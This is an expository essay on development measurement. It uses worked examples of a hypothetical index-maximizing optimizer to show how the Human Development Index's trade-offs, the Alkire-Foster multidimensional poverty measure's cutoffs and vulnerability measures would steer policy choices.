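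The HDI is not necessarily wrong to value schooling above its economic returns, because reading and understanding the news are valuable functionings whether or not they raise income. Giving up almost three years of life for one year of school is harder to defend, and UNDP's reports had never discussed whether such trade-offs were acceptable.

### What a maximizer would fund

Suppose the country with $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60 has 5 mean and 10 expected years of schooling. Its government can afford one of three programmes that cost the same. Clinics would add a year to life expectancy, roads would add $80 to yearly income per person, and schools would add four months to mean years of schooling. The country with $50,000, a life expectancy of 82, and 13 mean and 17 expected years of schooling can choose among programmes with the same effects.

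The table shows how much each programme would raise the HDI and how it would affect an arithmetic mean of the same components, the kind of average UNDP used until 2010.

| Programme | Poor country, geometric mean (HDI) | Poor country, arithmetic mean | Rich country, geometric mean (HDI) | Rich country, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 0.0038 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |
| Roads | 0.0050 | 0.0039 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
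| Schools | 0.0038 | 0.0037 | 0.0038 | 0.0037 |

An optimizer maximizing the HDI, which is the geometric mean of three indices, would build roads in the poor country and clinics in the rich one. If it maximized the arithmetic mean of those indices, it would build clinics in both. The people, the budget and the effects of each programme are the same under either mean, so whether the poor country gets roads or an extra year of life depends only on how the indices are averaged.

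The optimizer could also close existing clinics. If closing them lowered life expectancy by a year and freed enough money to raise incomes by $80, the HDI would go up.

The geometric mean offers some protection, because a year of life is worth more income in the index as life expectancy falls. At an income of $1,000, a year is worth $58 when life expectancy is 60 and $77 when it is 50, and the whole index drops to zero if life expectancy reaches 20. Under the arithmetic mean, a country can make up for the complete collapse of one component by doing well on the others.

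### Is the formula to blame?

Critics had complained from the start that the arithmetic mean treated the components as perfect substitutes, so that a gain of 0.1 in one always cancelled a loss of 0.1 in another. UNDP adopted the geometric mean for this reason. The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi drew on Ravallion's paper to argue that the new formula made Africa look worse. Francisco Rodríguez of UNDP replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a post for New York University's Development Research Institute.

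Rodríguez argued that the money value of a life-year was irrelevant to the HDI, and that calculating it was even "incorrect". He attributed the low values in poor countries to the diminishing weight the index gives to income. He also defended the geometric mean because it ended perfect substitution between the index's dimensions.

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion answered that it is inconsistent to object to perfect substitution while holding that trade-offs don't matter, because how easily one component can substitute for another is a matter of trade-offs. He agreed that perfect substitution was a flaw, but said that UNDP could have removed it without lowering the index's valuation of life in poor countries.

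Each is partly right about the cause. Under an arithmetic mean with today's bounds, an extra year of life is worth about 10% of income, which is $102 in a country with an income of $1,000 and $5,100 in one with $50,000. Most of the gap in this value between rich and poor countries therefore comes from taking the logarithm of income, as Rodríguez said. Switching to the geometric mean lowers the value in the poorer country from $102 to $58 and hardly changes it in the richer one. Ravallion found that the switch had lowered the value in all but eight of 169 countries. When he recalculated the HDI with only the averaging method changed, low-scoring countries, disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa, lost the most.

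The geometric mean has this effect because it gives more weight to whichever component is furthest behind. The poor country has a life index of 0.62 and an income index of only 0.35, so income gets more weight. But these indices, and therefore the prices, depend on the lower bounds UNDP chooses. If it set the lower bound for life expectancy at 40 years instead of 20, the poor country's life index would fall to 0.44 and its price for a life-year would double to $115.

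Rodríguez's claim that the prices are irrelevant is more defensible when the HDI is only used to describe countries. When a government chooses between clinics and roads to maximize the index, the prices determine its choice.

### Should a life-year count the same everywhere?

The economist Sudhir Anand objected to the geometric mean in 2018 on moral grounds. Under the arithmetic mean, another year of life expectancy adds the same amount to the index in every country. Under the geometric mean, it adds more where people are richer and better educated. In the table, for example, the clinics add 0.0050 in the rich country and 0.0038 in the poor one. Anand argued that this violates the "universality of life claims", the principle that life has the same value for rich and poor.

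In *On Human Development Indicators*, Fleurbaey (2018) replied that a year of life is worth more to someone who can spend it in good health and comfort. Anyone offered an extra year would rather have it with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's. He distinguished between how much an extra year improves a person's situation and how urgent it is to provide it. The improvement may be smaller for a poor person, but society can still give that person priority because they are worse off.

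Fleurbaey applies the same distinction to countries. He treats each country's HDI as a measure of how well that country is doing, and notes that UNDP publishes the list without a rule for combining the scores into a judgement of the world as a whole. Adding them up would be the wrong rule, because an international agency that maximized the sum of the two countries' HDIs, and could fund only one set of clinics, would build them in the rich country. Fleurbaey calls maximizing the sum "a very unappealing objective". If the agency instead maximized the sum of the logarithms, it would compare percentage gains. Clinics raise the poor country's HDI by 0.8% and the rich country's by 0.5%, so the agency would build them in the poor country.

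This answers Anand's worry about comparisons between countries, but not Ravallion's about trade-offs within one. Roads still raise the poor country's HDI more than clinics do, so an agency that gives that country priority over the rich one has even more reason to build roads there.

Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022), in *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, examined Anand's principle more formally. In its strongest version, adding a year to a life always has the same value, whatever the year is like. Adding a year at Ghana's standard of living to a life in Ghana would then be as valuable as adding a year at the American standard to the same life. This contradicts the principle that a life gets better when its quality rises, which implies that the year at the American standard is worth more. They also tested two weaker versions, which avoid the contradiction but imply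 that it doesn't matter how life-years are distributed between people.

These results count against universality as a theory of what makes a life good. They matter less if universality is a rule for public policy, which says that officials should not value an extra year of life less because the person living it is poor. Doctors follow a similar rule when they ignore their patients' incomes, even though a rich patient might enjoy the extra years more.

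Anand and Fleurbaey also disagreed about how far one component should make up for another. Fleurbaey places both versions of the index in a single family:

HDI = (⅓*L*ʳ + ⅓*S*ʳ + ⅓*I*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one component can replace another. The formula becomes the arithmetic mean as *σ* grows without limit and the geometric mean as *σ* approaches 1. Fleurbaey recommends a value no higher than 1, because long life, subsistence and schooling are each a precondition for living well. In the poor country, however, lowering *σ* also lowers the price of a life-year, from $77 when *σ* is 2 to $58 when it is 1 and $33 when it is 0.5. This is because a lower *σ* makes an optimizer focus more on the component that is furthest behind, which in this country is income.

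Anand also worried that, with the geometric mean, a country with no formal schooling scores zero however healthy or rich it is, and that moving a lower bound slightly greatly changes the scores of countries near it. Fleurbaey accepts that this is a challenge. He suggests setting zero at a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters, and checking whether conclusions hold under other choices. Illiteracy is not such a level, since someone who cannot read may still have a rich life and has usually learned a great deal at home, so he would add a constant to the years of formal schooling to represent informal education. This would also lower the index's implied monetary value for a year of schooling, which Ravallion thought too high.

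### Good rankings and good trade-offs

As a replacement, Ravallion preferred an index proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. It adds up the components, as the old HDI did, but gives each one diminishing returns. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

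An index can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, one hypothetical country might score 0.9 for life, 0.9 for income and 0.1 for schooling, while another scores 0.5 on all three. If an index reflects diminishing returns by averaging the square roots of the scores, the first country gets 0.74 and the second 0.71, so the first ranks higher despite its very low schooling score. The geometric mean ranks the balanced country higher, by 0.50 to 0.43.

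Zambrano traced the odd trade-offs and rankings to assumptions behind each index, and showed how to build an index without those assumptions. His method is to ask the public what the trade-offs should be. This is more transparent than leaving them implicit in a formula, though one set of weights would still apply to everyone.

His paradox helps explain why UNDP could publish the HDI for years without the trade-offs it implies causing much trouble. Income, health and schooling usually go together, so Iceland ranks above South Sudan under any reasonable weights. The weights affect the order of two countries only when each leads on some components, and a mistake in them then moves a country a few places. Readers can also look at the components and disagree with the ranking. Romania's government has no reason to halve people's incomes just because Georgia, where incomes are much lower, scores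 almost as well.

An optimizer would use the HDI to compare policies instead of countries, and many policies improve one component at the expense of another, if only because they compete for the same budget. The HDI's exchange rate between the components then determines which policy scores higher. An optimizer would also look for the places where that rate is most distorted, because there it could raise the HDI the most for the least money. In a country like Zimbabwe in 2008, it could accept a year's loss of life expectancy for a gain of 52 cents in income per person.

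Even with better prices, an optimizer could raise the HDI without regard to who benefits. The HDI uses national averages, so a gain averaging $80 per person counts the same even if it all goes to the richest tenth of the population. UNDP publishes an adjusted version that lowers each component when it is shared unequally, which reduces India's score from 0.700 to 0.490. Fleurbaey points out that because the HDI averages each component separately, it cannot distinguish a country where the same people are poor, ill and unschooled from one where different people bear each disadvantage.

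## Whom does a multidimensional poverty measure tell an optimizer to help?

To find out whether the same people are poor, ill and unschooled, we have to count the disadvantages each person has. Alkire and Foster's *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2009) introduced what is now the most widely used way to do this. An optimizer that minimized their measure would help only people the measure classes as poor, as they intended, but it would not usually start with the poorest.

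### Two cutoffs

The method has four steps:

1. Set a deprivation cutoff for each indicator, such as six years of schooling. Anyone below it is deprived in that indicator.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. A person's deprivation score, *c*, is the total weight of the indicators in which they are deprived.
3. Set a poverty cutoff, *k*. Anyone whose score is at least *k* is poor.
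4. Replace everyone else's score with zero. Alkire and Foster call this censoring.

If *H* is the share of people who are poor and *A* is their average score, the measure is

*M*₀ = *H* × *A*

This equals the average censored score of the whole population. If a poor person becomes deprived in something else, *M*₀ rises but *H* does not change.

The second cutoff is the new part. Researchers had usually classed people as poor if they had even one deprivation. Alkire and Foster object that with many indicators this can include most of the population, and that a single deprivation may reflect something other than poverty. Someone who is fasting, for example, may lack food and nothing else. But requiring people to be deprived in everything would leave out a person who lacks everything except good health. An intermediate cutoff gives some protection against mistaking a choice for a deprivation,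 which is a risk because the data nearly always record functionings rather than capabilities.

Alkire and Foster also interpret *M*₀ as a measure of "unfreedom", the counterpart of Pattanaik and Xu's count of options. Counting what people lack from a short list of important functionings is safer than counting options, because adding trivial options, such as more kinds of rubbish to sort, can't improve the result.

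The method can change who appears to need help. Alkire and Foster applied it to 45,884 American adults surveyed in 2004, counting people as poor if they had at least two of four deprivations: low income, poor health, no health insurance and no high school diploma. Hispanic people made up 37.5% of those with low incomes but 46.6% of the multidimensionally poor, largely because many lacked insurance or a diploma. African Americans made up 20.0% of the low-income group and 16.0% of the multidimensionally poor.

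### The global index

UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre led by Alkire, have used the method since 2010 for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI). The index has ten indicators in three groups, and each group has a third of the weight. It is easiest to express the weights in eighteenths:

- **Health:** nutrition and child mortality, 3/18 each.
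- **Education:** years of schooling and school attendance, 3/18 each.
- **Living standards:** cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets, 1/18 each.

The poverty cutoff is one third, or 6/18. Two deprivations in health or education are enough to reach it, but a household with no deprivations in either area reaches it only if it is deprived in all six living standards indicators.

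In Vanuatu, 27.8% of people are poor and their average deprivation score is 42.1%, according to UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025), so the MPI is 0.278 × 0.421 = 0.117. That average is about 7.6/18, not far above the cutoff of 6/18. Another 26.5% of people are "vulnerable", with scores from 20% to just under a third, but the index gives their deprivations no weight.

The latest edition, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people, of whom 1.2 billion (18.9%) are poor. In sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4% of people are poor. More than half of the poor are children. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people has risen by 51.5 million since the previous edition.

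Not all of this increase means that people's lives got worse. Only 13 countries had new estimates, and allAfrica's *Kenya*, a news report on the findings, attributes 15.8 million of the increase to revised population figures in the other 95. Angola and Zambia reduced the share of people who were poor, but their populations grew so fast that the number of poor people rose. Since *M*₀ depends on shares, an optimizer minimizing it in either country would count the change as progress.

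### One toilet for three households

Suppose a village has four households of five people each. An agency can afford to give one household a private toilet that meets the index's standard.

- The Abebes have a child out of school, cook with wood, and have inadequate sanitation and housing. They score 6/18.
- The Bandas have all these deprivations. In addition, one of them is undernourished, and none has completed six years of school. They score 12/18.
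- The Chirwas also lack anyone with six years of schooling, cook with wood and have inadequate sanitation, but are otherwise not deprived. They score 5/18.
- The Dubes have no deprivations.

The Abebes and the Bandas are poor, so *H* is 50%. Their average score is 9/18, so *A* is also 50% and the MPI is 0.25.

| Who gets the toilet | Their score | Share who are poor | Average score of the poor | MPI |
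|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| The Abebes | 6/18 → 5/18 | 25% | 67% | 0.167 |
| The Bandas | 12/18 → 11/18 | 50% | 47% | 0.236 |
| The Chirwas | 5/18 → 4/18 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

Giving the Bandas a toilet lowers each member's contribution to measured poverty by 1/18. Giving the Abebes one lowers each member's contribution by 6/18, because they no longer count as poor and their remaining deprivations, including a child out of school, stop counting. An optimizer would therefore give the toilet to the Abebes, although the Bandas' weighted deprivation score is twice as high.

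In general, when the agency removes a deprivation with weight *w* from someone with score *c*, that person's contribution falls by

- 0, if *c* < *k*
- *w*, if *c* − *w* ≥ *k*
- *c*, if *c* ≥ *k* but *c* − *w* < *k*

Removing one deprivation can lower a person's contribution by at most 8/18. This happens when someone with a score of 8/18 loses a health or education deprivation and drops to 5/18.

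The optimizer would eventually help the Bandas. Cutting their deprivation score from 12/18 to 5/18 would take them below the cutoff and lower each member's contribution by 12/18. That is a fall of only about 1.7/18 for every 1/18 removed, compared with 6/18 for the Abebes. If removing each 1/18 costs the same in every household, the optimizer starts with households at the cutoff and reaches the most deprived last.

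In *Counting and Accounting*, Santos, Lustig and Miranda Zanetti compare two rules for dividing a budget to reduce the MPI, one that lowers the index as much as possible and one that helps the poorest first. They point out that household size can make the rules choose different households, because one toilet serves everyone in a house and so lowers the index in proportion to how many people live there. If household sizes are ignored, they add, the rules coincide. However, the four households here are all the same size, and the rules still choose differently because of the drop in the MPI at the cutoff. The Bandas would need more than thirty members for a toilet to lower the MPI more in their house than in the Abebes'.

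### Improvements that do not count

The index also ignores any gain that stops short of an indicator's cutoff. A household is deprived in drinking water if fetching it takes at least 30 minutes round trip. Cutting the trip from two hours to 35 minutes leaves the household deprived, while cutting it from 31 minutes to 29 removes the deprivation. A family that switches from dung to charcoal is still deprived in cooking fuel. A household where nobody has finished six years of school is deprived in schooling whether its best-educated member has completed one year or five.

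A household is deprived in child mortality if a child under 18 has died there in the past five years. After five years that deprivation goes away without any help, and a household at the poverty cutoff would no longer count as poor even if nothing else had changed.

One version of Alkire and Foster's measure accounts for how far below each cutoff a person falls. If the cutoff is six years of schooling, a person has a gap of 5/6 when the best-educated member of their household has completed one year, and 1/6 when that member has completed five. Multiplying *M*₀ by the average gap across the deprivations of the poor gives *M*₁, which falls whenever a poor person gets closer to a cutoff. Squaring the gaps before averaging them gives *M*₂, which puts more weight on larger gaps.

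*M*₁ and *M*₂ need indicators measured in real quantities. Statisticians can rank dung, charcoal and gas as fuels, but any numbers they assign are arbitrary, and different numbers could reverse a comparison between two countries. *M*₀ avoids this problem by recording only whether a person is deprived, so it suits most of the available data. *M*₁ and *M*₂ would still have the drop at the poverty cutoff, because they too leave out the deprivations of everyone below it.

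### Inequality among the poor

Two poor people with deprivation scores of 9/18 together add as much to *M*₀ as one with 6/18 and one with 12/18. *Distribution-Sensitive Multidimensional Poverty Measures* (Datt 2019) criticizes counting measures for ignoring how a given set of deprivations is distributed among the poor. *Multidimensional Poverty & its Discontents* (Alkire 2012) accepts that similar average scores can conceal different distributions, and recommends breaking the index down by intensity to reveal them.

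In *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2019) offer a family of measures that raise each censored score to a power, *γ*, before averaging. A power of 0 gives the share of people who are poor, and a power of 1 gives *M*₀. A power of 2 gives what they call the squared count, under which the unequal pair is worse because 6² + 12² = 180 is greater than 9² + 9² = 162.

The table shows how the incentive changes at the cutoff. Each figure compares the fall in the measure from removing a deprivation weighted 1/18 with the fall from removing the same deprivation from someone who scores 6/18.

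| Power | Person at 6/18 | Person at 12/18 | Person at 18/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (share who are poor) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (*M*₀) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 (squared count) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.84 | 4.25 |

The squared count greatly weakens the incentive to favour people at the cutoff, but does not reverse it. Helping a person deprived in all ten indicators still lowers the measure slightly less than helping someone at the cutoff. With a power of 3, helping the most deprived lowers the measure most, but helping someone at 7/18 or 8/18 still lowers it less than helping someone at 6/18.

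A related problem is harder to fix. Suppose two households of the same size each score 6/18. Both have a child out of school, cook with wood and have inadequate housing. One also lacks a proper toilet, and the other lacks clean water. If an optimizer takes the toilet from the household without water and gives it to the other, their scores become 7/18 and 5/18. The household scoring 5/18 is now below the poverty cutoff and no longer counts, so their combined contribution per person falls from 12/18 to 7/18, even though the other household has all the same deprivations and two more. The total also falls if the scores are squared, from 72/324 to 49/324. It rises only with a power of about 4.5 or more, and at a power of 5 a person deprived in everything counts 243 times as much as someone at the cutoff. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that *M*₀ can fall when such a change lifts a household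 out of poverty, and report that Datt and others think measured poverty should always rise. Without a poverty cutoff the squared total would rise, from 72/324 to 74/324, but it would then include anyone with a single deprivation, which Alkire and Foster introduced the cutoff to avoid.

Alkire and Foster still prefer *M*₀ as the central measure, because it has a property that they call dimensional breakdown. Once it is settled who is poor, *M*₀ is a weighted sum:

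*M*₀ = *w*₁*H*₁ + *w*₂*H*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*H*₁₀

Each *H* here is the share of people who are both poor and deprived in that indicator, so a government can see how much schooling or sanitation contributes to the total. Alkire and Foster proved in 2016 that no measure can be broken down this way and also respond to inequality among the poor. The breakdown requires that a poor person's lack of a toilet always add the same amount to the total, but a measure that responds to inequality must add more when she lacks many other things.

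They therefore recommend publishing the squared count alongside *M*₀. They also derived a way to divide the squared count between indicators, which gives an indicator more weight if the people deprived in it have high scores. In *Distribution and Dynamics*, Alkire, Foster and colleagues propose a form of variance as a separate measure of inequality, and UNDP publishes a figure for inequality among the poor separately. Separate figures work for a reader who can look at several numbers, but an optimizer minimizing *M*₀ would ignore the inequality figure unless somebody specified how much of an increase in *M*₀ to accept for less inequality.

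As another remedy, Santos and colleagues suggest raising the poverty cutoff so that the measure covers only the poorest. But at a cutoff of 9/18, the optimizer would ignore the Abebes completely, and the incentive to favour people exactly at the cutoff would grow from sixfold to ninefold.

### Arbitrary weights and shared scores

Like the HDI, the MPI has implicit trade-offs. Having a child out of school counts exactly as much as lacking electricity, clean water and a proper toilet together. In a description reproduced by Our World in Data, OPHI justifies the weights by saying that health, education and living standards are roughly equal in importance. Alkire and Foster say weights are value judgements that should be open to public debate. They admit that any choice of deprivation cutoffs is also somewhat arbitrary, and advise checking whether conclusions still hold after small changes.

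Conclusions about whole populations often hold when the poverty cutoff changes. In the American data, *M*₀ was highest for Hispanic people and lowest for white people whether the cutoff was one, two, three or four deprivations. Yalonetzky (2012), in *Conditions for the most robust multidimensional poverty comparisons using counting measures*, worked out when a comparison holds for every possible choice of weights and cutoffs.

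An optimizer's decisions are much more sensitive to the poverty cutoff. It would give the village's toilet to the Chirwas with a cutoff of 5/18, the Abebes with 6/18, and the Bandas with 7/18. The village could have a higher MPI than its neighbour under all three cutoffs, and the optimizer would still help a different household each time.

The weights can also depend on which questions a survey asked. If an indicator is missing, OPHI transfers its weight to the others in the same group. In a country without data on nutrition, child mortality therefore gets a third of the total weight, and the death of one child is enough for a household to be counted as poor.

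Critics also object that the index gives everyone in a household the same score. If one person is undernourished, it counts all of them as deprived in nutrition. OPHI replies that the available data require this, and that the approach assumes household members share the benefits and harms of each other's achievements. That assumption is reasonable for a toilet and fairly reasonable for schooling, since one educated person can read letters for the rest, but it is much weaker for food. OPHI accepts that the index does not measure disparities within a household.

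An optimizer could save money by exploiting these rules. It would pay for only one person in each household to finish six years of school. If two sisters were out of school, sending only one would not improve the household's score, so it would send both or neither. It would also have no reason to give extra food in a poor household to a hungry girl rather than her well-fed brother, unless the food was enough to end her undernourishment.

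### National targets

Santos and colleagues count 24 countries with an official national MPI, 11 of them in Latin America. Colombia was among the first, and Foster's *Poverty Measurement and the Distribution of Deprivations among the Poor* lists its official index as one of the method's main applications. Governments can choose their own indicators, weights and cutoffs.

The index is appealing partly because it responds quickly. Alkire and Foster note that a government that improves education can see the effect on measured poverty directly, instead of waiting years for incomes to rise. The breakdown by indicator also suggests which ministry has most to do. Santos and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Barbieri and Higgins of how a multidimensional measure can influence the way money is divided between ministries.

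However, the breakdown can give a ministry credit for something it did not do. Before the agency gives the Abebes a toilet, half of the village is poor and deprived in school attendance. Afterwards only a quarter is, because the Abebes no longer count as poor, even though no child has started school. Alkire and Foster caution that each indicator's figure depends on all the other indicators, because together they determine who is poor.

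The choice of target also matters. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals call on countries to halve the proportion of people living in poverty by 2030, according to national definitions. This is a target for *H*, which doesn't fall when a poor person is helped but remains poor. The village could meet it with the Abebes' toilet alone. UNDP instead reports progress in the MPI, which 33 of the 89 countries with data over time have halved in fewer than 15 years. Halving the MPI is a better test because helping the Bandas would lower it, though by less than helping people at the cutoff.

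Published figures can help show whether a government has concentrated on people near the cutoff. The average score of the poor is unreliable for this because it rises whenever the least deprived leave poverty, as it did from 50% to 67% in the village. The share of people in severe poverty, which OPHI defines as a score of at least 50%, is a better sign. If the poverty rate falls sharply, the share in severe poverty barely changes, and the vulnerable group grows by about as much as poverty shrinks, most of the people who escaped poverty probably moved just below the cutoff. This could also happen without deliberate targeting if the poorest live in places that are harder to reach. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know which households the government helped and what their scores were beforehand.

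## How can the security of a capability be measured?

Measuring a capability at a single point in time doesn't show whether it will last. A household that has just escaped poverty may fall back the next year. UNDP calls households "vulnerable" if their deprivation scores are slightly below its poverty cutoff, but this label is based on their current deprivations, not their risk of acquiring more.

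Suppose that Ana and Boris rent identical flats. Each year, Ana has a 5% chance of losing hers and Boris has a 30% chance of losing his. If these risks stay the same and nobody who loses a flat finds another, their chances of still having one after ten years are:

Ana: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%
Boris: 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 3%

A measure of security needs to cover both how easily people lose a capability and how easily they get it back. If a person who loses a flat has a 60% chance each year of finding another, Boris will be housed about 67% of the time in the long run and Ana about 92%.

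### Level and security

*Disadvantage* (Wolff and de-Shalit, 2007) argues that people are disadvantaged when their functionings are insecure, even if their current level is adequate. It replaces capability with "genuine opportunities for secure functioning". *On Fertile Functionings* (de-Shalit and Wolff, 2013) reports that Nussbaum has since adopted a version of the idea under the name "capability security".

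A risk can harm people before anything goes wrong. Someone afraid of being attacked may pay for taxis or stop going out. A tenant who expects to be evicted may put off having children. *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (Herington, 2019) likewise observes that people at grave risk of a loss seem badly off even if they are lucky enough never to suffer it.

Wolff and de-Shalit count a risk as a disadvantage when people have no reasonable way to avoid it, but not when they take it willingly, for the thrill or in the hope of gaining something. An optimizer that ignored this distinction and minimized every risk would discourage people from starting relationships or becoming parents.

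Multiplying level by security, the obvious way to combine them, would score a guaranteed income of £2,000 the same as an income of £4,000 with a 50% chance of losing it all. Wolff and de-Shalit reject this method because it hides the difference between the two situations. They prefer a bar chart in which the height of each bar shows the level of a functioning and the width shows its security. The chart keeps both pieces of information, but an optimizer would still need a rule for choosing between a plan that makes the bars taller and one that makes them wider.

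### Losses that spread

One loss can lead to others. A worker who loses their job, for example, may no longer afford good food. People may also put one functioning at risk to protect another. Wolff and de-Shalit describe a man in Israel who took a job guarding a supermarket during the Palestinian uprising because his family needed the money, even though suicide bombers were killing guards. A measure of income would include his pay but not the risk to his life.

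Wolff and de-Shalit call a disadvantage that causes others "corrosive", and a functioning that improves others "fertile". Removing a corrosive disadvantage does not always undo its effects. Ending parental abuse, for example, may not end the drug addiction it led to. They also discuss Susan Mayer's finding that extra parental income does little for children once their basic material needs are met. They reply that poverty may still be corrosive, even if more money beyond that point is not fertile.

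To find out which functionings matter most, they interviewed nearly 100 people in Britain and Israel, including unemployed people, patients, refugees and the professionals who worked with them. The first round had 38 interviewees, and the second, held only in Israel, had about 60 more. They showed interviewees a list of 14 categories based on Nussbaum's and asked which three were most important. Six stood out: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and the use of sense, imagination and thought.

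Many interviewees thought affiliation, which includes friendship and belonging to a community, helped people keep other functionings. A formerly homeless man recalled that neighbours in a London slum had supported his family until the government demolished the slum. The community then broke up, and his family became homeless and unemployed.

Wolff and de-Shalit acknowledge that their interviews carry no statistical weight. They also cite a study of Israelis who were 70 in 1990, in which 61% of those who had felt lonely had died by 2002, compared with 29% of the others. This fits the interviewees' view, but illness may also have made some people lonely. Anyone optimizing capabilities needs to know whether loneliness itself shortens lives, since organizing social clubs will not save lives if loneliness is only a symptom. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises the book but notes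 that Wolff and de-Shalit admit few data exist for ranking people by their disadvantages.

### Measuring the threat of poverty

Economists have gone further in measuring the security of income and consumption. The simplest measure of vulnerability is the probability that a household will be poor in a future period. Researchers estimate it from the household's characteristics and how much its income, or that of similar households, has varied. They often class a household as vulnerable if the probability exceeds a cutoff.

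This measure ignores how poor the household might become. Calvo and Dercon (2007), in *Vulnerability to Poverty*, define vulnerability as the size of the threat of poverty, judged before anyone knows what will happen. They begin with axioms that a good measure should satisfy and present a family of measures that meet them. For one household, it can be written as

*V* = 1 − E[*x*ᵃ], where *a* is between 0 and 1

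Here *x* is the household's future consumption divided by the poverty line, capped at 1, and E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. Consumption above the line in good outcomes therefore cannot offset shortfalls in bad ones, and each further loss below the line adds more to the measure than the one before.

Suppose that the poverty line is $100 a month. A pensioner is certain to have $95. A driver has a 30% chance of having $75, and a farmer has a 10% chance of having $25. Otherwise, each of them has $150. With *a* = ½, the measures are:

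| Person | Probability of poverty | Expected shortfall, as a share of the line | Calvo and Dercon's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner | 100% | 5% | 0.025 |
| Driver | 30% | 7.5% | 0.040 |
| Farmer | 10% | 7.5% | 0.050 |

The first and last columns rank the three people in opposite orders. An optimizer minimizing the probability of poverty would give the pensioner $5 a month. One minimizing Calvo and Dercon's measure would spend the same amount, on average, on insurance that pays the farmer $50 in a bad month. The insurance lowers the farmer's score by 0.037, while the $5 lowers the pensioner's by 0.025. But the insurance would not reduce the probability of poverty, because the farmer would still be poor in a bad month.

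Another approach, set out in *Vulnerability as a Measure of Chronic Poverty*, separates low consumption from uncertainty:

Vulnerability = [*U*(*z*) − *U*(E*c*)] + [*U*(E*c*) − E*U*(*c*)]

Here *c* is consumption, *z* is the poverty line and *U* converts consumption into welfare. The first bracket is the loss from having low consumption on average, and the second is the loss from not knowing what consumption will be. In *Measuring Vulnerability*, Ligon and Schechter (2002) estimated the welfare lost to poverty and to risk among Bulgarian households in 1994, and found that the two losses were about equal. Shocks that affected many households together mattered more than shocks to a single household.

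Unlike Calvo and Dercon's measure, this one lets good outcomes offset bad ones. If *U* is a logarithm, a household with an even chance of having $60 or $200 scores −0.09. Although this household has a 50% chance of being poor, it counts as less vulnerable than one certain to be at the poverty line.

Adding up individual scores can also miss the danger of many people becoming poor at once. Suppose each of the 100 households in a village has a 10% chance of becoming poor in a given year. If their misfortunes are separate, about ten households will become poor in a typical year, and the other ninety could help them. If the risk comes from a drought that would hit everyone, each household's chance may still be 10%, but the result would be much worse because few could help the others. Calvo and Dercon, in *Vulnerability to individual and aggregate poverty*, propose measures for whole populations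 that depend on how correlated people's risks are.

### Several deprivations at once

The same approach can cover health, schooling and housing by averaging a household's possible deprivation scores instead of its possible incomes. The Chirwas, for example, have a score of 5/18, just below the MPI's cutoff of 6/18. Suppose that next year they have a 20% chance of a child leaving school and a 20% chance of someone becoming undernourished. Each would add 3/18 to their score.

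If the two risks are independent, there is a 32% chance that one occurs, which would give a score of 8/18, and a 4% chance that both do, which would give 11/18. Otherwise, the index counts the Chirwas' score as zero. The expected score is

0.32 × 8/18 + 0.04 × 11/18 = 3/18

If the two misfortunes always occur together, the expected score falls to 0.2 × 11/18 = 2.2/18, because the Chirwas would less often score above the poverty cutoff. Minimizing the expected MPI would therefore favor having the misfortunes occur together, the opposite of what Wolff and de-Shalit recommend. Squaring the scores narrows the difference, and cubing them reverses it, so that the misfortunes count as worse when they occur together.

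### Checking the forecasts

To check a forecast, researchers have to follow the same households over time and compare the predicted risks with what happens. If a model gives each of 100 households a 30% risk of poverty, about 30 should become poor. But even a model that gets every probability right can be bad at identifying which households will become poor.

Suppose 100 households have a 30% risk of becoming poor and another 900 have a 5% risk. About 75 will become poor, 30 from the first group and 45 from the second. An agency that helps only the high-risk group will miss 60% of those who become poor, and 70% of the households it helps would have stayed out of poverty without help. The help may still spare those households the anxiety and precautions that come with a high risk.

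Estimating the probabilities correctly is hard too. Researchers with only one survey have to infer a household's risk from differences between similar households. Some of these differences are permanent, so a household with a low but steady income may appear to have an unstable one. Acting on the forecasts also makes them harder to check. If the agency protects the high-risk households, few of them will become poor, and the original forecasts will look too pessimistic. Helping a random half of the high-risk households would allow a fair test but leave the other half unprotected.

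### Options that depend on goodwill

Some options are insecure in a way that probabilities may not show. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to give his poor subjects food, excellent teachers and medical treatment abroad. They can use or decline these benefits, and he will probably remain generous. Pettit accepts that their prospects are good but denies that they have the capabilities, because the ruler could take everything away.

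Pettit defends this by comparing it with adaptive preferences. A prisoner does not become free by learning to like prison, and he argues that people who depend on a powerful person's favour likewise do not become free by learning to flatter him. Someone is free to choose between two options only if they would get whichever they preferred, without depending on another person's favour.

Pettit's view allows people to rely on others. The police can increase citizens' freedom by preventing crime, provided that citizens could force them to change if they stopped serving the public. The ruler's subjects have no such power over him. Pettit offers his argument as a defence of Sen's approach. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had taken the opposite view to Pettit's, that people have access to whatever they have, however they got it.

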